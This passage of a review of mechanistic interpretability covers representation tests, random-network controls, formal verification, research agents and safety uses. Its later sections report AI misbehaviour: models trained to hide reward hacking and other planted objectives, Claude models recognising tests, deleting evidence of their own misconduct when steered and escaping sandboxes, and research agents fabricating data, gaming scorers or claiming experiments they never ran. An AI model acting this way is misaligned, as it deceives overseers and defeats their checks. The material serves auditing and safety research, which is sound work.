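*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can, that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that every layer can lead to every possible output. It also assumes that the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps. Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for current models, though some can fail.

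The earlier carry example shows roughly why this happens. Swapping in the carry from 30 + 47 should change a model's answer to 17 + 25 from 42 to 32. A flexible φ could identify 17 + 25 from the activation, then put the carry in one entry and everything else in the others. After the swap, φ⁻¹ could compute the new answer and return an activation that makes the model output 32. Because φ would have done the arithmetic, the test would succeed even if the model never computed a carry.

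Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps in practice. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and an algorithm that first decides whether the names are in the order ABAB or ABBA and then picks the right name. With a non-linear φ, the swaps worked perfectly in Pythia language models whose weights were still random. They also worked, though not always perfectly, in trained models too small to have learned the task.

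In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, task accuracy began to rise around training step 3,000. An eight-layer φ gave nearly perfect results from the start of training. A linear φ came close only in the fully trained model, and its success roughly followed the model's ability at the task.

The proof guarantees only that a suitable map φ exists. In a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, one algorithm stayed near 50% with every φ the researchers trained, and they attribute this to φ being too small.

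The simplest way to make the test informative again is to allow only linear maps, but this assumes that the network stores the variable linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they may also have learned part of the task.

Another restriction is that φ must work on new material. When the test sentences contained names absent from φ's training data, the swaps mostly failed. This check detects a map that has memorised its examples, but not necessarily one that has learned addition, since that map would also work on new sums.

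A third option is to weigh the accuracy of the map φ against its complexity. Researchers tried this with probes but never agreed on how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. Sutter and colleagues don't offer a general rule either. Reporting results for several maps, and for an untrained copy of the model, would at least show how much of the success comes from φ.

### Swaps that activate a dormant pathway

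A linear swap can also succeed for the wrong reason. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described an "interpretability illusion" in which patching a direction activates a normally dormant pathway.

In a small artificial example, an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for prompts about Paris and −1 for prompts about Rome, but no later layer uses it. The second would strongly affect the answer if it changed, but it is 0 on every real prompt. The model gets its answer from somewhere else.

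We can now use the DAS formula to swap along the direction r = (0.71, 0.71), which combines the two entries. The Paris activation is (1, 0) and the Rome activation is (−1, 0), so r·h_other − r·h is −1.41. Adding −1.41 times r to (1, 0) gives (0, −1). This changes the second entry from 0 to −1, which changes the answer.

Swapping either entry separately has no effect, because later layers ignore the first and the second is the same for both prompts. Setting both entries to zero has no effect either. Swapping along this direction changes the output only because it uses information from the first entry to activate the unused second entry. An experimenter who saw only that change would wrongly conclude that the direction stores the city and that the model uses it. DAS could learn such a direction.

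Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, one argument in the reply is that an explanation found with DAS is still useful because people can use it to predict and control the model. The artificial case partly supports this argument, since r·h correctly distinguishes Paris from Rome and swapping along r changes the answer.

Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is resolved once both sides state what they want from an explanation. That seems right, but the goals lead to different conclusions about the same direction, which would be useful for steering the model but a poor guide to how it normally answers. Anyone who claims that a direction explains how the model normally answers should also swap the parts of the direction separately and test whether removing them matters.

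### Random networks as a control

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had deliberately tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on noise give about 50 false positives.

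*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has the same weakness. Researchers have used saliency maps, probes, SAEs, circuit discovery and causal abstraction to obtain plausible results from networks with random weights. Correcting for the number of tests removes only the easiest of these cases, because a random network scrambles its input but keeps much of the information, which a probe can often recover.

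The paper's basic control is to repeat the whole analysis on networks that have the same design but random weights. If there are N of them, and n score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + n) / (1 + N)

For example, if 3 random networks out of 100 do as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 random networks, p can still fall below the 5% threshold, since it is 1/21, or about 0.048, if none of them does as well as the trained one.

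Comparing a model with random versions of itself changed the results of three probing experiments. In one, linear probes used the activations of BERT, an early Google language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive. The probes beat guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 random versions of BERT. In another, probes for parts of speech beat those on the random versions only in the middle layers.

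The third experiment used probes on Pythia 160M to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The random versions of the model kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better, and their advantage was clear by the end of the network. So the trained layers do add geographical information, but much of what a probe finds is already in the token vectors.

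BERT may still represent sentiment, but the comparison shows that a probe's accuracy on these reviews is not good evidence that BERT's layers computed such a representation.

Other controls are narrower. Randomising a single block tests whether that block contributes, and shuffling the labels tests whether the probe would find a pattern even where none exists. The paper also recommends that researchers report how much their results vary with the data, random seed and analysis details, and state whether a claim is about prediction or causes. Several of these checks require no more than one run of the model. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

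However, a wrong explanation can easily do better than a random-network control. For example, the claim that only A matters would do so in the network with two copies of X.

### Known answers and proofs

Researchers can also test their methods on models whose workings they know in advance, as they did with ACDC and in the MIB benchmark. These tests can reveal errors that a faithfulness score misses. But a method that succeeds on such models may still fail on a model that learned its own solution during training.

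Formal verification needs no known answer. It uses mathematical proof to show that a network has some property for every input in a region, not just for the inputs someone tried. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied it to circuits in image models. Their first guarantee is that

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of the chosen images

Here f_G is the full network's score for the right answer, f_C is the circuit's score when everything outside it is set to zero, and δ is the largest difference allowed between the two scores.

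The proof relies on software that calculates limits for the values inside the network. For instance, if an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its weight is 2, its contribution lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Such software normally checks one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues joined the full network and the circuit into one network with a shared input and used the software to check the difference between their outputs. Their search starts with the full network and removes a part only if the guarantee still holds without it.

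They compared this with an ordinary search that checks only the chosen images. Each circuit covered three images.

| Task | Removable parts | Average circuit size, ordinary / proven | Ordinary circuits that meet the guarantee | Average time to find a proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
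| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The ordinary search took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the region around the images. Adding a few parts was enough to meet the guarantee.

A second guarantee addresses the choice of replacement values in ablation, such as zeros or averages. It requires the circuit to work for all values that inputs in the region could produce in the parts outside it. Only 33–63% of circuits found by ablating with zeros or averages met this requirement. Finding circuits that met it took up to 90 minutes on average.

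These are the strongest guarantees of faithfulness described so far, but they cover very little. Each guarantee holds only for small changes to a few images, and the digit network has only about 10,000 parameters. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, not counting its neurons or connections. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification software can't handle state-of-the-art models, but expect it to improve.

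A proof that an explanation is faithful also doesn't show that it is the only one. Hadad and colleagues give an example of a network that combines six parts by XOR and always outputs its second input, x₂. One part copies x₂, so it is a circuit by itself. Another part copies x₁, and a third computes x₁ XOR x₂. Together these two form a second circuit, because combining them cancels x₁ and leaves x₂. Both circuits give the correct output for every input and need all their parts, yet they have no part in common.

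Hadad and colleagues use this example to distinguish several meanings of "minimal". Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts would select the single copy of x₂, but this rule gives no reason to think that the smaller circuit is the better account of the network.

### Are these mechanistic explanations?

In philosophy of science, a mechanistic explanation shows how a system's parts, their operations and their organisation produce a phenomenon. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka take this definition from William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen and consider mechanistic interpretability a natural extension of it. They view a neural network as a complex system made up of many mechanisms. They hold that researchers can break the network down into small, meaningful components and study it much as neuroscientists study the brain.

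Joachim Stein, in *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, argues that central examples from the field fail to provide mechanistic explanations. He starts from the argument that some systems are too complexly organised to divide into parts with functions of their own, and that neural networks seem to be among them. If so, either the networks are simpler than they look or the field's explanations are not really mechanistic. Stein argues that the evidence counts against the first possibility.

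The answer may differ between behaviours. The network that adds modulo 113 comes close to meeting the definition, because researchers know what its parts represent and how it combines them. Factual recall in Llama 3.1 8B is distributed and redundant, so it fits Stein's description better. An explanation of such a process could still help people predict and change what the model does, even if it didn't identify parts with separate jobs.

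## Which other problems does the field list as unsolved?

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Sharkey and colleagues published in January 2025, is one list of the field's unsolved problems. It includes dividing a network into parts and checking explanations, along with other problems. Its 29 authors came from AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, research organisations such as EleutherAI and FAR AI, and universities including MIT and Tel Aviv. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, combined their views on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences, so individual authors may disagree with parts of it.

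Sharkey and colleagues divide the open problems into three groups: methods and foundations, applications, and the field's place in society. In the third group, they worry about modest results being used to support false claims. One example is a 2023 submission to a UK parliamentary committee, in which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem. Sharkey and colleagues call this claim false.

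They count a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal. The progress required depends on the goal. Detecting one kind of behaviour may require only rough descriptions of a few components. Researchers would have to describe nearly all of a network, on every kind of input, to claim that nothing in it would ever make it misbehave deliberately. Their highest standard for a method is that it competes with the best alternatives on a realistic task.

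Later work has reported results on several of the problems:

| Problem | Position in January 2025 | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the network | Every candidate part had known faults | Still no accepted unit |
| Checking explanations | Researchers often treated hypotheses as conclusions | A shared benchmark exists, but conflicting explanations can pass the same tests |
| Automating the work | Language models labelled features, but people explained circuits | Agents explain small circuits with mixed success |
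| Computation over many tokens | Most work explained a single token | Several early methods, with little agreement between them |
| Other kinds of model | Mostly image classifiers and text models like BERT and GPT | Circuit tracing also works on models that read or generate images |
| Formal guarantees | Proofs for toy models | Proofs for circuits in small image classifiers |

### The cost of large dictionaries

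A sparse dictionary usually has more weights than the layer it describes. Each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 latents, each with an encoder vector and a decoder vector of 2,304 numbers, for a total of about 340 million weights. Ten of these SAEs would have more weights than the model. Saving one layer's activations for the 500 million training tokens would take 2.3 terabytes at two bytes per number. Researchers can avoid storing the activations by running the model again whenever they need them.

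Cross-layer transcoders need even more storage per feature. In an 18-layer model, a feature in the first layer has 18 decoder vectors, one for each layer it can write to, and a feature in the last layer has one. If every layer has the same number of features, the average is 9.5 decoder vectors per feature. Including the encoder vector, each feature needs 10.5 vectors on average, compared with 2 in a per-layer transcoder.

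Sharkey and colleagues left open whether the compute needed for dictionaries grows faster or slower than model size. Estimates by Ameisen and colleagues suggest that it grows faster, since a transcoder for Gemma 2 9B takes about 18 times as much compute as one for the 2B version. But these are only two estimates for one method, and the amount of compute also depends on how many features the researcher wants.

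Even a huge dictionary can miss much of the information in a model's activations. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 had 16 million latents, but when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. A larger and sparser dictionary would reduce the error, but in the extreme case each latent would stand for a single training example and explain nothing.

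Companies have published analyses of GPT-4 and several Claude models but keep the models' sizes secret. Among open models, Goodfire announced SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B in January 2025, and its *You and Your Research Agent* mentions work on reasoning models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Anthropic's studies of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 described earlier used the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders, which don't need a dictionary. Natural language autoencoders also take a lot of compute, because they require training two more copies of the model.

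### Human labour and research agents

Someone also has to work out what the features mean. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and a person who spent one minute labeling each would need 250 years at 2,000 hours a year.

Explaining a circuit is slower. Researchers form a hypothesis about a component from experimental results, design prompts to test it, and start again if it fails. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) that this has typically taken several people substantial time. Researchers have also tended to choose tasks that are easy to define, a practice Sharkey and colleagues call "streetlight interpretability". Attempts to explain arbitrary circuits have been less successful.

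Automation is most advanced in circuit search and feature labelling. Most search methods start over for each new behaviour, though *MechRL* is an exception. Delphi, a library from EleutherAI, is a common tool for automating the SAE labelling procedure described earlier.

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's descriptions of 50 latents in Gemma 2 2B by hand and rejected 19. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and three were unclear or too long. Two were wrong, including one that described a latent for tokens ending in "u" as detecting short substrings. The other seven described the input, but the latent was about the next word.

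They then built an agent, a language model that chooses and runs its own experiments. It could write new test sentences, steer the model under study and revise its description of a latent. They scored descriptions by combining the usual prediction test, on whole texts and on single tokens, with a comparison of text embeddings. On 27 latents, the agent averaged 81.6% and Delphi 83.8%. Human experts averaged 67.6%, although they had written their descriptions to meet the standards that Delphi's had failed.

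Parkhamchuk and Payne see this as weak evidence that the problem lies in the latents, many of which have no clean meaning to describe. Their examples suggest that the score is at least partly to blame. For one latent, Delphi's description, "so far", scored 97.5% on predicting whole sentences, while a human description that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. The agent also tailored its descriptions to the scorer, and once rephrased one 45 times to gain two percentage points. It rarely used steering, which doesn't raise the score but could have revealed which latents are about the next word. Describing each latent cost between $0.39 and $1.70, so describing 30 million would cost $12–51 million.

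*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) also uses agents to look for features. One agent refines explanations by testing competing hypotheses, while another writes sets of prompts and retrieves features that distinguish the sets.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* tested how well an agent called HyVE could explain circuits in 84 small transformers whose workings were known. Other researchers had built these transformers by compiling short programs into weights, then retraining the networks to make the weights look more natural. HyVE was given each circuit and had to assign every component one of five role labels, describe the component in words, and say what the whole circuit did. It also tried to explain ten components of an addition circuit in Llama 3 8B.

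| Model behind the agent | Correct role labels | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without errors | Quality of test plans (0–2) | Correct descriptions in Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 1.24 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.41 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 1.71 | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | 0.71 | Not tested |

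The role labels make the agents look better than they are. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 44% of the time, and the written descriptions scored at most 0.59 out of 1. The three strongest models usually formed hypotheses that fit their observations, but had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its attempts to run code failed. When studying Llama, Gemini 3.1 Pro often assumed that a component caused the answer because the answer could be read from it.

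The same paper tested Claude Code, a general programming agent, on 31 of the tasks, using the same model as HyVE's Claude version. Claude Code described the overall task correctly as often as HyVE did. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network and guessed from the examples. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that an agent ran the experiments.

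Testing an AI agent on well-known circuits is also a problem because the model may remember the published explanations. Haklay and colleagues tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six published circuit analyses. Its explanations came fairly close to the published ones, but on the whole no closer than those the same model gave in one go from a fixed set of results. When asked about the Mary and John circuit without any data, Claude recited specific heads and their roles. The researchers then mixed random noise into the experimental results. Performance hardly changed until noise made up more than about 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. Claude must have used the evidence to some extent, but its memory may have helped it cope with the noise.

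Published explanations are an imperfect standard. Earlier researchers labelled one attention head in Pythia 160M a previous-token head, but in a check on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the output. They used the size of this change as the distance between two heads, and measured how much closer each head was to its own group than to other groups. For the Mary and John circuit, the experts' groups scored 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups scored −0.28. The test can show that the heads in a group belong together, but not that the group's description is right.

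Some agents run whole experiments. Goodfire gave one a genomics model, an SAE and the E. coli genome, and asked it to find interesting latents. The agent found one for ribosomal RNA that Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported. But Goodfire describes other agents that made up data when a bug blocked them, presented failures as promising, or treated an obviously faulty 100% accuracy as a breakthrough. A second agent can catch some of these errors, but human checking is still the main bottleneck.

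*Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents, because the experiments need only a model and some compute, and ablation can test many of the claims. The speaker's group built MechEvalAgent, which reads a study's text and reruns its code. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) reports that MechEvalAgent found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed in 30 studies by people and agents. According to the talk, agents sometimes claimed to have run ablations that weren't in the code. The speaker adds that nobody yet has the tools to evaluate the agents that check this research.

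### Reasoning over thousands of tokens

Sharkey and colleagues point out that many abilities span several predictions, while most research looks at one at a time. A reasoning model, which is trained to write out intermediate steps, may produce thousands of tokens before it answers, and each becomes part of the input for the next. An attribution graph for the final token might show only that the model copied the answer from the end of its reasoning.

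AIGI, a group at Oxford University, cautions in its *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) that a reasoning model's written steps are not a reliable guide to what happens inside it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's invented calculation of a cosine is an example. AIGI uses the example of a doctor who doubts an AI system's diagnosis and asks for its reasons. A reasoning model could show the doctor its written steps, but the doctor could not rely on them to learn how it reached the diagnosis.

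Researchers have therefore tried to measure which steps matter. They can keep the text fixed, prevent later tokens from using one step, and see how the model's predictions change. They can also disable a step and let the model rewrite everything after it. The two methods can give different results. Suppose the model concludes that x = 4 in step 3 and repeats it in step 6. With the text fixed, blocking step 3 may have little effect on the answer because step 6 still contains the result. If the model rewrites everything after step 3, it may never reach that result, or it may work it out again.

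*Thought Anchors* (2025) introduced methods for finding the most important steps in a model's reasoning, including one that masks a step and scores how much other steps depend on it. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared these scores with labels marking which steps build on which in the text. In tests with Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B on competition mathematics and difficult science questions, the scores predicted the labelled links no better than choosing the most recent steps did. A manual check of 30 high-scoring links missing from the labels suggests that annotation errors don't explain this result.

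*Thought Anchors* may still have identified the right steps, because a sentence can follow logically from an earlier one even if the model didn't use the earlier one to produce it. But the logical structure of an argument can be quite different from the computation that produced it, and explaining why a model gave an answer requires understanding the computation.

*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) lets the model write again. It splits the reasoning into sentences and lines, scores them, and selects the two with the highest scores as anchors. It then ablates each anchor at layer 18 in a separate run, and compares the accuracy of the final answers with that of a run that ablates a control step from a similar position. Each run scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the two anchor scores are averaged. One problem can therefore only give a difference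 of 0, 0.5 or 1 in either direction, so the measure needs many problems to be informative. An anchor can also be the step that states the final answer, in which case its importance is unsurprising. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the paper reached the same conclusion without this measure.

Other methods, such as the probes that predict success partway through and the graphs that combine selected tokens from each sentence, cover different parts of the process. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) calls such research, including its own, "necessarily fragmented", and says that proving causation in large models remains difficult. Nobody has yet traced a long piece of reasoning from beginning to end the way researchers traced the Mary and John circuit.

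### How mechanisms form and change

Most explanations so far describe a trained model. If researchers knew how circuits form during training, they might be able to predict what a model will learn. In the standard example, Catherine Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads appear at about the same time as the model gets better at using earlier parts of its prompt. Sharkey and colleagues describe this link as a correlation.

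Some evidence suggests that abilities arrive in stages, but a sudden jump in a test score doesn't necessarily mean a sudden change inside the model. If all ten tokens of an answer must be right, a gradual rise in accuracy per token from 80% to 95% lifts the share of fully correct answers from 11% to 60%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent leaps in ability have this kind of cause. Looking for the circuit behind an ability at several points during training could show whether something new had formed.

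Studies from 2024 and 2025 that Sharkey and colleagues cite suggest that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing circuits or makes shallow changes to them. It can also hide an ability without removing it. For example, if a circuit adds 5 to the logit of an answer and fine-tuning adds a component that subtracts 6, the model stops giving the answer, but removing the new component brings it back. An explanation of the original circuit would still be correct after fine-tuning, but would no longer predict the output.

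Dictionaries may transfer less well. SAEs trained on pretraining text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data had them. Reusing an old dictionary could therefore mean missing the behaviour that fine-tuning was meant to add.

Whether findings carry over to other models depends on the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks learn similar features and circuits. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that, if it is true, researchers could apply what they learn from toy models to the largest ones. Some results are encouraging. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 2B both have "Texas" features, for example, and some methods also work on state space models, an alternative to the transformer. But the hypothesis is hard to test with SAEs, because two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model can learn largely different latents. A mismatch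 between the latents found in two models therefore needn't mean that the models differ.

### What outsiders can study

Nearly all the methods described so far need the model's weights. Outsiders studying a closed model can usually change the prompt and compare many answers, but they can't train a probe, patch an activation or build an attribution graph, so they can't check Anthropic's results on Claude directly. Sharkey and colleagues note that companies have made major contributions to the field, but also publish selectively and often have a financial interest in the results.

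Published weights are enough to study a finished model, but research on how circuits form also requires copies saved during training, and preferably the training data and several versions with different random starting weights. Sharkey and colleagues include most of these in their criteria for a good "model organism", a network that many groups could study in depth, as biologists study fruit flies. They say researchers have mostly used models that meet only some of the criteria. The Pythia models include copies saved throughout training, but they are small by current standards.

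Hardware also limits the size of the models researchers can study. *ReasoningFlow* tested reasoning steps only on models with 32 billion parameters because larger ones didn't fit on the available device.

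## What has the research been used for?

Companies have full access to the models they build, and some now use interpretability in their own safety work. Google, for example, monitors Gemini with the probes described earlier. Researchers call methods that read or change a model's activations white-box methods. To find out what these methods add, researchers have to compare them with black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs and are usually simpler.

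### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

An alignment audit is a search for unwanted behaviour when the auditors don't know what to look for. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Sam Marks and others tested whether people could carry one out. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers intended, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams examined the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

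That result alone doesn't show that the teams needed access to the model's internals. Marks and his co-authors also used two black-box techniques: making the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and removing the chat format so that the model continues plain text. A model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it in either setting. However, in another 2025 experiment, by Jordan Taylor and others, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly in tests.

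A human team can audit a given model only once, because the team then knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore gave the job to an agent and built many more models for it to examine. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions of each behaviour, for 56 models in total. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from invented documents describing it. All 56 were also trained not to confess. The milder form of this training used only examples of answers that reveal nothing, and the stricter form also penalised confessions.

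The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It made 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool | Success rate over all models |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Plain text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
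| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The white-box tools were SAE features, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering vector. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessions, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering towards honesty did harm because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

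White-box tools sometimes helped the agent a lot. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, in 8 with SAE features and in 14 with activation oracles. But it found this in 15 with either of two black-box tools that used a helper. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and no white-box tool helped the agent discover this. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour in nearly every run.

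The comparison isn't quite fair to white-box tools. Without a helper, the three black-box techniques did no better than chat, so much of their advantage came from the helper. Apart from steering, the white-box tools ran on a fixed set of 50 general prompts, so the agent couldn't use them to follow up a suspicion. Text completion also suits models trained on documents, because that training teaches them to produce documents about their own behaviour. It succeeded on those models more than 80% of the time.

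The agent also failed to use some good evidence. One model cheated on coding problems by writing the expected test results into its code. SAE features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might make better use of the same features.

White-box tools should be most valuable on models that reveal little in conversation, but no tool of either kind raised success by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training. Models that develop bad behaviour without anyone planting it could be even harder. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, which may make planted behaviours unusually easy to find.

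*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar experiment on models with planted biases in clinical questions. Its agent had 15 turns, and each use of a white-box tool took two turns. Black-box audits did better on models that stated their bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. Success on these models may therefore not carry over to models that never mention their bias.

### Steering a model away from suspecting a test

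An audit can also mislead if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes an attempt to measure this effect by examining the model's internals. Fortune (2025) reported that the model often recognised when it was being tested.

The main test used 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence. It never did, but in more than 80% of them it wrote that the situation looked like a test. To look for the cause, Anthropic's researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and used it to compare the final model with an early snapshot from post-training, the later stage of training in which the model learns to act as an assistant. Features for fake or fictional content were among those whose activations had grown most on these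 scenarios and other tests of misbehaviour.

The researchers then steered the model away from ten features of this kind. They also used four directions computed by subtracting activations on one sentence from activations on another, for example "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". Suppressing each direction made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. In one such scenario, the model normally refused to delete files that exposed its own misconduct, and did not mention a test. With one direction suppressed, it deleted the files. The model may therefore have recognised the test when it refused, even though it didn't write so.

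Steering with ten random SAE features at the same strength caused no misaligned actions, so steering strength alone doesn't explain the misconduct. But a direction for "this is a test" might also partly represent "behave ethically", and suppressing it would then cause misconduct by weakening the model's ethical behavior. Anthropic considers this unlikely but can't rule it out. On an earlier snapshot, the features also only weakly predicted which runs would involve misconduct when the model wasn't steered.

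Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research, but the rate stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 main scenarios and in over 40% of the sabotage ones. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests, but that it had also improved for other reasons, and recommended making white-box audits a standard part of testing before release.

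Black-box methods had already shown that the model recognised tests, since it often wrote that it was being tested. Exaggerating the differences between its output probabilities and Sonnet 4's made this even clearer. Steering added an estimate of how the model would behave if it were less suspicious. The black-box alternative, which Anthropic also recommends, is to build tests that the model can't distinguish from real use. Fortune mentions evaluators from two outside organisations, but Anthropic ran the steering experiments itself.

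### Internals in the system cards of 2026

Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Steering modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions from the operator, and had limited effects elsewhere, according to the result quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic says the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests, or suspicion may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also be suspicious in real life. Thezvi argues that it shouldn't be hard to test which explanation is right.

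Anthropic used interpretability to examine reckless or destructive actions that Mythos 5, released in June, sometimes takes in pursuit of a user's goal. The analyses indicate that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive as it takes them. If so, teaching it which actions are wrong would not be enough to stop them. Anthropic also reports that the model doesn't always put its awareness of a test into words, so anyone relying on its text alone would underestimate how common that awareness is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists as a limitation the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

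Evidence from model internals is only one input to Anthropic's overall judgement of risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributes the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". The outside testing described in this context in the summaries for both releases covered the models' ability to do AI research.

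Test awareness has since become a bigger problem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. The model was also tested in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it could solve only by escaping a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment). It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. A more suspicious model may also be more careful during tests, so these numbers don't show how much its behaviour in real use has improved.

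Anthropic rated the new model's risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, drawing on interpretability, external testing, transcripts and monitoring during training. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model before release, but they did not necessarily check Anthropic's interpretation of its activations. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees with the rating but complains that such ratings are still ultimately based on intuition, whatever data the company collects.

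### Features behind emergent misalignment

OpenAI researchers used an SAE to investigate a side effect of fine-tuning. Jan Betley and others had found in 2025 that training GPT-4o on code with security flaws made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. The OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), reproduced this with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery.

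They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer and measured each latent's average activation on 44 test questions, before and after the harmful training. They took the 1,000 latents whose activation had increased most, steered with each one, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The most effective latent responded to the speech of morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers.

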